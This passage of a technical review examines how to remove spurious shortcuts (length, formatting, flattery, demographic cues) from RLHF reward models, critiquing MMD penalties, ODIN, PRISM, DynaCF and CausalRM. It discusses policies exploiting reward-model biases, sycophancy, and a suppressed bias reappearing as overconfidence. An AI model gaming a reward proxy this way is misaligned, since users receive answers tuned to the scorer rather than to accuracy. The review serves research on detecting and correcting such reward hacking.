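$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m' \in [M]} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD here means the squared form. A planted phrase needs only two bins, one for answers with the phrase and one for answers without it. The experiments on length used 10, 20 and 30 bins.

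Using more bins makes the penalty sensitive to smaller differences in length, since the penalty doesn't measure length preferences within a bin. But the formula sums over pairs of bins instead of averaging, and 10 bins form 45 pairs while 30 bins form 435, so the same $\lambda$ has roughly ten times the effect with 30 bins.

The paper is inconsistent about what it matches. The text applies MMD to the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, but the printed objective applies it to the final scores. Matching representations is stricter, because anything computed from them, including the score, then has the same distribution in every bin. MMD is also harder to estimate for representations, which consist of thousands of numbers, than for single-number scores. Removing all information about length from the representation might also leave the model unable to check whether an answer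 keeps to a requested word limit. The causal argument requires only that the score distributions match.

Like the tie loss, the squared penalty has little effect when the bonus is small. Suppose quality scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and long answers get a bonus of 0.3. The squared MMD between long and short answers is then only 0.017, although policy training can greatly amplify a 0.3 bonus. The penalty's gradient shrinks with the bonus, but the Bradley-Terry loss still favors using a feature that predicts the labels, so some of the bonus will usually remain.

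Small batches add noise. In the length experiment, each batch contained 128 preference pairs, or 256 answers. Spread evenly over 30 bins, these give about nine answers per bin, or four if the penalty treats chosen and rejected answers separately. Two groups of four scores drawn from the same normal distribution have an average squared MMD of 0.21 by the estimate above, which is more than the 0.18 that corresponds to a real difference of one standard deviation between the groups. Leaving out each score's comparison with itself removes this upward bias, but the estimate still varies a lot from batch to batch.

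### Which variant the causal graph supports

The objective above uses the marginal penalty. Wang and colleagues also tested the conditional penalty, which compares the bins separately for chosen and rejected answers. They tested it because developers mostly care whether a policy can produce answers like the chosen ones.

Their causal graph supports the marginal penalty, for the same reason as in the book-review example. Every path between the spurious factor and the part of the text that it does not influence runs into a collider, here either the true reward or the label. (The paper's own sentence on this point names the part that does not affect the label, which length may well influence. The argument works only for the part that length does not influence, so this is probably a slip.)

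The conditional penalty holds a collider fixed. Suppose every pair has one long and one short answer, and each is equally likely to be good or bad, regardless of length. Labellers pick the better answer, or the longer one if both are equally good. The table shows the share of answers that are good.

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Chosen | 67% | 100% |
| Rejected | 0% | 33% |

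A scorer that gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones is invariant to length and incurs no marginal penalty. It does incur a conditional penalty, because short answers score a third of a point higher on average than long ones among both the chosen and the rejected answers. Adding a third of a point to every long answer would equalise the averages in both groups, so the conditional penalty pushes the reward model towards the labellers' bias for long answers.

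Veitch and colleagues derived these conditions for one text with one label, but a preference label depends on a prompt and two answers. The prompt causes two further problems.

### When the prompt affects both length and quality

The prompt can affect both the length of an answer and its correctness, making it the kind of common cause that Veitch and colleagues name as their main limitation. Suppose easy questions get short answers that are mostly correct, and hard questions get long answers that are often wrong. The marginal penalty would then penalize a scorer that measured only correctness, because short answers would score higher on average. Dividing the answers into chosen and rejected would not solve the problem.

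The penalty can also fail to detect a bias. Suppose a reward model prefers the longer of any two answers to the same prompt. Each factual question has two short answers, which the model scores 1 and 2, and each story request has two long ones, which it scores 3 and 4. The squared MMD between short and long answers is 1.16, as before. If the model now subtracts 2 points from every answer to a story request, the MMD falls to zero. But the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change, because both scores in a pair fall by the same amount, and the model still scores the longer answer higher in every pair.

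A policy trained with this reward model would learn the same preference for length as before. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that the best policy under a KL penalty does not change when the same amount is added to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Narrower bins help because they more often put the two answers to a prompt in different bins. A penalty that compared answers only with others to the same prompt would avoid the problem.

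*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with a method called DIR. DIR takes the difference between the two answers' internal representations, which cancels anything the prompt adds equally to both. It then trains a small classifier to predict from this difference which answer has the unwanted feature, for example which is longer, and trains the reward model to make the prediction fail.

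### The planted phrase

Wang and colleagues' first experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In a dataset of 1,727 questions, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer with 80% probability and the rejected answer with 20% probability. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on chosen answers, trained reward models on the pairs, and used PPO to train a policy with each reward model. Then they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt.

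The results are the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase, averaged over three PPO runs. Because this criterion is strict, the last column shows how often individual answers would have to contain the phrase to produce each result, if the rate were the same for every prompt.

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers | Implied rate per answer |
|---|---|---|
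| Plain | 92.67% | 99.8% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% | 99.1% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% | 96.8% |

The published reduction from 93% to 20% may be less dramatic than it looks. The phrase could have gone from nearly all answers to slightly fewer, or it could have disappeared completely for most prompts and stayed for the rest.

If the phrase had no effect on the reward, its frequency would have stayed about the same as after fine-tuning. If that was 80%, as in the chosen answers, the chance of finding the phrase in all 50 answers would be about 1 in 70,000. So even the conditional penalty probably left some preference for the phrase. A very small preference would have been enough, because the KL coefficient in PPO started at only 0.01. With that coefficient, a reward bonus of 0.03 multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 20 at the optimum, which would raise its frequency from 80%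 to 99%.

The experiment also provides little evidence about sycophancy. In every prompt, the user asked a question and then tentatively suggested an answer. According to the paper's template, the suggestion was always correct, so "Yes, you are right." was true. The test measures whether a reward model learns to favour a stock phrase, not whether the penalty stops a policy from agreeing with a user who is wrong.

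The conditional penalty's success seems to contradict the causal graph, but the graph does not describe this dataset. Labellers did not choose answers because they contained the phrase. Wang and colleagues added the phrase after the labels existed, with a probability that depended on the label:

correctness → label → phrase

The conditional penalty is the right one for this chain, as it is for anti-causal data. Answers with the phrase are correct 80% of the time, compared with 20% for those without it, so the marginal penalty would push a scorer away from the right solution, which is to measure only correctness. The conditional penalty's success with a planted feature is therefore weak evidence for using it on real preferences.

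### Length

The second experiment used preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 10, 20 or 30 length bins and five penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100, then ran PPO with four KL coefficients, for a total of 60 combinations. As a baseline, they trained a plain reward model and subtracted a length penalty during PPO. They tuned this baseline about as thoroughly, with 56 combinations.

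The paper compares each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model before PPO. In the plots, the smoothed curves for both variants lie above the baseline's, and the best trade-offs come from policies trained with the MMD penalty. The paper gives no single figure for the improvement. Its score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, which makes differences look larger than an ordinary win rate would. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70 rather than 60.

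In a separate test, reward models trained with different penalty strengths ranked 50 sampled answers to each prompt. Shorter answers ranked higher as the penalty increased. This should happen as a preference for long answers disappears, but it would also happen if the reward model began to favour short answers, so the direction of the change doesn't show which penalty strength is right.

For a developer, the comparison with a tuned length penalty is still the most useful of the four experiments. Subtracting a fixed amount per token is the obvious simple alternative, but it treats every answer alike. The preferences here came from judging finished answers, so the data fit the causal graph better than in the planted-phrase experiment. Both variants beat the baseline, and neither is reported as clearly better than the other.

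### Concepts in reviews

In the third experiment, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues filtered reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon so that all the positive ones in a training set were linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The correct label was the chosen answer, and the other label was the rejected one.

Two of the measures are accuracy on reviews with the concept and accuracy on reviews without it. The third, Bias@C, is above zero if the concept makes a model more likely to answer "positive" and below zero if it makes "negative" more likely. The table averages over each dataset's three concepts and ignores the sign of Bias@C.

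| Dataset | Reward model | Size of Bias@C | Accuracy without concept | Accuracy with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Plain | 13.9 | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| | Marginal | 3.8 | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| | Conditional | 0.6 | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | Plain | 18.2 | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| | Marginal | 11.7 | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| | Conditional | 6.2 | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | Plain | 9.9 | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| | Marginal | 2.3 | 58.3% | 65.3% |
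| | Conditional | 1.8 | 84.2% | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty has the lowest average bias on all three datasets. It also greatly improves accuracy on Yelp and Amazon, but on IMDB accuracy falls by about 15 points, to not much better than guessing. A classifier that guesses has no bias, so the loss of accuracy may explain part of the drop in bias there. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two variants and leave explaining it to future work.

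The plain model's results are surprisingly poor for an eight-billion-parameter model on such an easy task. The paper's table has no row for the fine-tuned policy before PPO, so it is unclear whether the MMD penalty made the Yelp classifier better or the plain reward model had made it worse.

The conditional penalty may have reduced bias more because of how the pairs are built. The concept is in the review, which is part of the prompt, so both answers in a pair belong to the same group. Suppose a reward model relies entirely on the concept, scoring "positive" 1 and "negative" −1 if a review mentions food, and the reverse if it doesn't. Every review then contributes one score of 1 and one of −1, so the score distributions are the same with and without food, and the marginal penalty is zero.

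The conditional penalty can detect this shortcut if some negative reviews also mention food. The chosen answer for those reviews is "negative", which scores −1, so chosen answers score 1 or −1 in the food group but always 1 in the other group. If food appeared in all the positive reviews and none of the negative ones, chosen answers would always score 1 and the conditional penalty would be zero too. Features of the prompt are a poor fit for a method that compares groups of answers, although real reward models don't score this symmetrically and the marginal penalty did help on Yelp.

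### Demographic groups

The last experiment used real preferences from HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues kept the 35,567 examples that contained a word from a list of demographic terms and sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. They evaluated the trained policies on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. In the explicit version, the question states the person's age, race and gender. In the implicit version, it states the age and gives a name that suggests the person's race and gender.

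A statistical model then estimated how strongly each attribute affected the decisions. Lower coefficients mean less discrimination.

| Policy | Explicit, average | Implicit, gender | Implicit, race | Implicit, age | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Plain | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Marginal | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
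| Conditional | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

Both penalties reduce the overall average discrimination, and the largest part of the improvement comes from age in the implicit questions. The effect of race changes much less. Implicit gender discrimination is higher with the conditional penalty than with the plain reward model. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 1,000 ordinary HH-RLHF prompts with those of the plain policy, and the penalty had little effect on the win rate.

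The marginal penalty does better overall here, as the causal graph predicts for labels that people gave after reading the text. The conditional penalty did better in the experiment where the researchers added the feature after labelling, so both results agree with the theory. However, one experiment of each kind is limited evidence, and the paper reports no repeated runs for the demographic test.

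The reduction in discrimination also carried over to prompts quite unlike the training data. The reward models trained on everyday conversations, while the test consisted of formal decisions about loans, promotions and medical care.

### Later comparisons

Ng and colleagues built their own version of the MMD reward model as a baseline for their method, CARD, which scores answers using a representation made independent of the spurious feature. All the reward models were small networks on top of BERT embeddings, and they did not train a policy. For the MMD model, they tried five penalty strengths and used whichever performed best.

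The researchers also ran harder versions of two of the experiments. In the planted-phrase test, some users suggested a wrong answer, and the phrase then appeared only in rejected answers. In the concept test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They varied the strength of each correlation in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy, averaged over eight trials.

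| Reward model | Planted phrase | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 31% |
| MMD | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The MMD penalty helped slightly in both tests. In the concept test, the model still did much worse than random scoring, so it must have kept relying on colour and size after they stopped predicting sentiment. This fits the argument about prompts above. The two concepts separated positive from negative reviews in training, and a reward model that relied on them entirely could satisfy either penalty.

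These results come from competitors and from much smaller models than Llama-3 8B, and Ng and colleagues report one MMD model rather than both variants. Still, the results suggest that the large improvements in the original concept experiment depend on details of the data or training procedure.

The MMD model matches the scores of groups defined by the spurious feature. Li and colleagues left it out of their planted-phrase test because its code was not public. They also object that it could give different answers the same score, because they mistakenly describe it as matching the scores of chosen answers with those of rejected ones. The objection is still partly right about the marginal penalty. When 80% of the answers with a phrase are chosen and 80% of those without it are rejected, matching the two groups also pulls the scores of chosen and rejected answers together.

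The test of DIR used the same phrase in a different dataset. In the most heavily altered version, the phrase was added to 80% of the data and appeared in the chosen answer 70% of the time. Adding the phrase to the rejected answers in the test set lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, but DIR's only from 87.2% to 86.2%. DIR had a smaller effect on length bias. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between score and length was 0.53 for the ordinary model and 0.47 for DIR, although some of the remaining correlation may be due to longer answers having better content.

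### Features that nobody measured

Yang and colleagues object that the MMD penalty requires naming a feature in advance, and that it is hard to foresee every feature a policy might exploit. Even a feature that is easy to name can be hard to measure. Wang and colleagues identified demographic groups by keywords, but their list for elderly people includes "old", which can also describe objects, and they treat "sophisticated" as a sign of middle age. Errors like these put answers into the wrong bins, so the penalty equalises scores between groups that only partly match the intended ones.

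Removing one feature can also make a policy rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this in a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a simple length penalty subtracted from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

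An MMD penalty on length could have the same effect, since it does not restrict how the reward model scores confident wording. The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature. Telling these cases apart requires measuring several features in the trained policy's answers. None of the 30 bias-reduction studies the paper surveys reported enough evidence of this kind.

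The penalty equalises scores across length bins only for the answers in the preference data. Scores for the new answers a policy produces during training may still differ by length, even if the scores on the preference data matched perfectly. Equal distributions also do not guarantee that changing the length of a particular answer will leave its score unchanged, as with the scorer that rewarded bold text in programming answers and penalised it in history answers.

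## Margins, weights and correlation penalties

An MMD penalty requires sorting answers into groups, which becomes impractical when a developer names several irrelevant features. Ten length bins, ten levels of flattery and two kinds of formatting make 200 groups, or about one answer per group in a batch of 256. A correlation penalty needs no groups, so a developer can add one for each feature. Other methods act on individual preference pairs. They require a larger score gap for some pairs or give some pairs less weight.

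### Two heads for length and quality

ODIN, a baseline in several of the experiments above, is an early example of a correlation penalty. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores, $r_Q + r_L$. A second loss term uses the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between scores and answer lengths in each batch:

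$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Minimising this term makes the output of the length head $r_L$ correlate with length and removes that correlation from the quality head $r_Q$. A third term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards orthogonality. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy against $r_Q$ alone.

Chen and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people. On the test set, the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03.

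| Test pairs | Ordinary model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Chosen answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Rejected answer is longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Labellers chose the longer answer in 66% of these pairs. The table implies that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. So ODIN still favoured the longer answer more often than the labellers did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length.

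The likely reason is that the correlation penalty, like the MMD penalty, can miss a length bias within prompts. A model can score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher and offset this by scoring all answers lower on prompts that call for long ones.

ODIN still improved the policies. Chen and colleagues compared policies at similar answer lengths, and GPT-4 and eight college students both preferred those trained with ODIN. Matching lengths makes the comparison a fair test of quality, but it doesn't measure how much length bias remains. *CoLD* (2025) uses similar penalties for reward models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution.

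### What a correlation misses

Pearson correlation also detects only linear relationships. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 to answers of 200 words and no bonus to answers of 100 or 300 words. If the three lengths are equally common, the correlation between length and bonus is zero, but a policy would still learn to write 200 words whatever the question.

Real reward models do have curved preferences. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the reward rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among very long ones. Their method trains a small network $f$ to predict the reward from length alone, then penalises the correlation between the reward and this prediction. If $f$ fits perfectly, it equals the average reward at each length, and

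$$\text{Cov}\big(r, f(\text{length})\big) = \text{Var}\big(f(\text{length})\big)$$

The covariance can then be zero only if the average reward is the same at every length, so the penalty also detects curved preferences. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time, because the curve changes as the reward model does. Li and colleagues make the same objection to Pearson penalties. Their method, DIR, instead limits mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent.

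### PRISM's margin and penalty

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, address several features at once with a method called PRISM. Simple rules measure an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary. GPT-4o rates other features, such as flattery and tone, from 0 to 10. PRISM first measures how similar two answers are in these features:

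$$K(y_w, y_l) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

$\Phi_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\omega_j$ is a width, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. $K$ is 1 for two answers with identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

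where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and feature $j$ in the batch. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ rise from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then fall to 0.06.

Suppose a chosen answer has 250 words and a flattery rating of 6, and the rejected one has 150 words and a rating of 2. With widths of 100 words and 2 rating points, the similarity is $e^{-1} = 0.37$ for length and $e^{-4} = 0.02$ for flattery. Equal weights give $K = 0.19$, so at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ the loss subtracts 0.019 from the score gap. It would subtract 0.1 if the answers matched in both features. At a score gap of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.273 for the mismatched pair and 0.289 for a matched one.

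The kernel term therefore makes training updates slightly larger for pairs that the named features can't explain. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the increase is at most about 10.5%. The margin doesn't depend on the direction of a difference, so a pair in which the longer answer lost gets the same margin as one in which it won. Because the weights $\alpha_j$ are learned by minimising the same loss, training can reduce the margins by shifting weight to the features in which answers usually differ most.

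A length bonus cancels out when two answers are equally long, so giving more weight to length-matched pairs does little to correct it. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the correction. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.025 to the loss. A shortcut that predicts 60% of the labels lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by at most 0.020, so the penalty can outweigh that reduction. A shortcut that predicts 80% of them can lower the loss by 0.19, far more than the penalty adds. Ye and colleagues do not test either term alone.

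PRISM's list of features also includes helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. A good reward model's scores should correlate strongly with helpfulness, but PRISM penalises that correlation. The method can handle many features, but someone still has to decide which ones to penalise.

### Is flattery a group action?

PRISM's theory treats a change in a spurious feature as a *group action*. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. Switching an answer between bold and plain text fits this description, since switching twice restores the original. An invariant kernel averages the similarity of two answers over all their transformed versions:

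$$\mathcal{K}(y,y') = \int\!\!\int \kappa(gy,\, g'y')\, d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g')$$

For bold text, this is the average over four combinations of versions. Adding or removing bold therefore leaves the result unchanged.

Changes in length and flattery don't fit the theory's assumptions. Shortening can turn many different answers into the same one, so it can't be reversed without knowing what was removed, and 50 words can't be cut from a 20-word answer. The theory also requires a *compact* group so that it can average over all transformations with equal weight, but there is no uniform distribution over unlimited amounts of padding. Finally, it represents answers as points on a sphere and transformations as something like rotations, and adding a compliment is unlikely to rotate every answer in the same way.

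Ye and colleagues prove that random feature maps can approximate the invariant kernel. Such a map compares an answer's transformed versions with random vectors and records how often the result falls below various thresholds. The training loss, however, replaces these maps with length, flattery and the other measured features, so its kernel $K$ measures what an invariant kernel would ignore. Padding an answer, for example, changes $K$ but would leave an invariant kernel unchanged. The theory therefore doesn't justify the loss, though it may have inspired it.

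### PRISM's results

Ye and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of eight public datasets and tested it on two benchmarks outside the training data. On RewardBench, their model averaged 87.8, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same mixture. Most of the gain came from the Reasoning category, where the score rose from 86.4 to 93.1.

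The other benchmark, RM-Bench, contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
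| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 71.0 |

PRISM has the highest average of the models compared, but it does worse than guessing on Hard, the split that tests for stylistic shortcuts, where several other models score higher. Yet its scores on the same benchmark have almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. PRISM's features do not include Markdown, which may explain part of the 44-point gap between Easy and Hard. The rest may come from a preference for longer answers within each prompt, as with ODIN.

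Ye and colleagues also used PRISM to choose the best of eight answers and to label pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval-2, the resulting policies had higher win rates than those from an ordinary reward model, RRM or ODIN, and their answers were of moderate length. They report no repeated runs for any of these results.

### Weighting pairs by how fragile they are

PRISM's features are fixed properties of the text. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that a longer or better formatted answer does no harm if the reward model would prefer it anyway, so their method tests which features the reward model currently relies on.

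Before training, simple rules produce up to four altered versions of each chosen answer, or six for code. The rules remove Markdown, cut repetition, or replace confident and flattering phrases with neutral ones. A version of a chat answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. The threshold is 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, and all numbers must remain.

Let $m$ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and $m_k$ the gap after replacing the chosen answer with altered version $k$. At each training step, the current model computes a sensitivity $s$ and a weight $w$:

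$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

The second term counts preference flips, and $\mu$ sets their importance. The weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike the rewrites in Crome, the altered versions are never training examples, and adding them as extra preference pairs worsened the results.

Suppose a bold answer scores 2.0 and beats a plain one that scores 1.5. Without the bold text it scores 1.2, so the gap changes from 0.5 to −0.3. With $\mu = 0.5$, the sensitivity is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

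Recomputing the weights makes the correction self-limiting. In the earlier example, only the chosen answer was bold in 36% of pairs and only the rejected one in 16%, so a scorer that saw only bold text learned a bonus of 0.81. Under DynaCF, removing the bold text changes the score by the bonus $b$, so the first group gets weight $1-b$. The second group keeps full weight because its chosen answers have no bold text to remove. Training then settles where

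$$b = \ln\frac{36(1-b)}{16}$$

which gives $b \approx 0.36$. The bias falls by more than half but doesn't disappear, because the weights return towards 1 as it shrinks.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset.

| Model | Training | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
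| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Accuracy on Hard rises, while accuracy on Easy hardly changes. A model that only stopped using style would lose accuracy on Easy, where style points to the right answer, so DynaCF must also have improved the models' judgement of content. The gains are much smaller for the larger model, and they almost vanish on RewardBench 2. Training takes 12 to 13% more compute. The paper doesn't compare DynaCF with RRM, Crome or PRISM on the same data, or test whether it leads to better policies.

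With the smaller model, computing the weights once before training reduced the RM-Bench average from 69.0 to 66.4, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1. Liu, Miao and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the preferences that the test is supposed to detect. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) also reweight examples during training, but their aim is to stop reward models for images and text from relying on the text alone.

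### When the down-weighted pairs are informative

A pair can be sensitive to an edit for a good reason. The 55% threshold lets a rule cut a large part of a chat answer, and if the cut removes a useful warning, the score should fall. DynaCF still treats the fall as evidence of a shortcut and gives the pair less weight.

Another problem is that the flip count includes pairs the model already ranked wrongly. Suppose the chosen answer is plain and scores 1.0, while the rejected one is bold and scores 1.8. Removing a filler phrase from the chosen answer lowers its score to 0.95. The gap barely changes, from −0.8 to −0.85, but the pair counts as a flip because the gap is negative. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and its weight drops to 0.45. This pair contradicts the model's preference for bold text and could have helped correct it.

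Removing suspicious pairs can reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues added formatting bias to a dataset, then trained an ordinary reward model without the format-biased pairs. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 49%, but its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points across the four sections of a filtered RewardBench. DynaCF uses a minimum weight to guard against this, and Liu, Miao and colleagues found that a small positive minimum worked best.

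Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, traced such a loss to particular pairs. They sampled slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and measured how each training pair's loss varied with the losses on RM-Bench. From this they estimated how reweighting each pair would affect the benchmark, and chose weights meant to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. They swapped the labels of the pairs whose weights came out negative, about 5% of the data.

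Retraining a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with these weights raised accuracy on Hard from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered it on Easy from 87.6% to 73.6%. The largest loss was on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the loss of accuracy came from 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which a full answer had beaten a refusal no more than half as long. These pairs fit a preference for length, but training on them also discourages a reward model from rewarding needless refusals. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the loss of accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13. The gain on Hard did not shrink, so down-weighting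 these pairs had not helped remove the bias.

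## Splitting the representation into relevant and irrelevant parts

Penalties and weights require a feature that someone can measure or edit. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, which its final layer turns into a score. If training could split this representation into relevant and irrelevant parts, the score could depend on the relevant part alone, and nobody would have to list the irrelevant features. It is hard to find a signal that distinguishes the two parts, because the preference labels can't do so when an irrelevant feature predicts them.

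### CausalRM's two vectors

In CausalRM, Yang and colleagues start from the language model's representation $h$ of a prompt and answer. An encoder converts $h$ into two shorter vectors: $z^c$, with 128 numbers, for the causal factors, and $z^{nc}$, with 512, for the non-causal ones. During training, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number and draws a random value from that normal distribution. A linear layer computes the reward from $z^c$ and never receives $z^{nc}$. The training objective is

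$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^c_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^c_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the rewards computed from $z^c$.
- $\mathcal{L}^c_{\text{KL}}$ is an *information bottleneck*. It measures how far the distribution of $z^c$ for each answer departs from a standard normal distribution. If every answer had exactly that distribution, $z^c$ would contain no information, so anything that $z^c$ does contain adds to the loss.
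- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error of a decoder that reconstructs $h$ from both vectors. It discourages the encoder from discarding information.
- $\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}}$ puts the same kind of cost on information in $z^{nc}$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the *adversary*, another linear layer, which predicts preferences from $z^{nc}$.

The adversary learns to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. A *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the gradient of this loss before it reaches the encoder and the language model, so training updates both in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse. In the experiments, $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.05 and the other three coefficients are 0.001.

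### Where a predictive shortcut goes

No term in this objective refers to spurious features. The table shows where each term pushes information about a feature, depending on whether the feature predicts the training labels.

| Term | Feature that predicts the labels | Feature that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss | into $z^c$ | no effect |
| Bottleneck on $z^c$ | out of $z^c$ | out of $z^c$ |
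| Reconstruction | into either vector | into either vector |
| KL term on $z^{nc}$ | out of $z^{nc}$ | out of $z^{nc}$ |
| Adversary | out of $z^{nc}$ | no effect |

If longer answers win more often, length predicts the preference labels, as correctness does, and the objective treats the two alike. The adversary pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, but reconstruction still requires it to be encoded somewhere, and the preference loss draws it into $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. Features that don't predict the labels can stay in $z^{nc}$, but they were unlikely to become shortcuts anyway. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary had a clearer target because it removed a recorded variable, the labeller's aim.

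Only the bottleneck keeps length out of $z^c$, and its penalty is small. Suppose one number in $z^c$ records length, with random noise a tenth as large as its overall spread. The KL term is then $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per answer, which adds 0.0046 to the loss for a pair. A length shortcut that predicts 60% of the labels correctly can lower the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.020, over four times as much. Increasing the bottleneck penalty would also penalize recording correctness more heavily.

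### Results on mathematics and dialogue

CausalRM nevertheless performs well. Yang and colleagues trained it on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and separately on HH-RLHF dialogues, then trained policies with PPO. Their baselines include GoalRM, which trains the representation with an additional contrastive loss, and InfoRM, which has a bottleneck but only one vector. The table gives averages over three runs, for test data from the same source as the training data and from other sources.

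| Reward model | Preference accuracy, mathematics (same / other) | Preference accuracy, dialogue (same / other) | Policy's accuracy, mathematics (same / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
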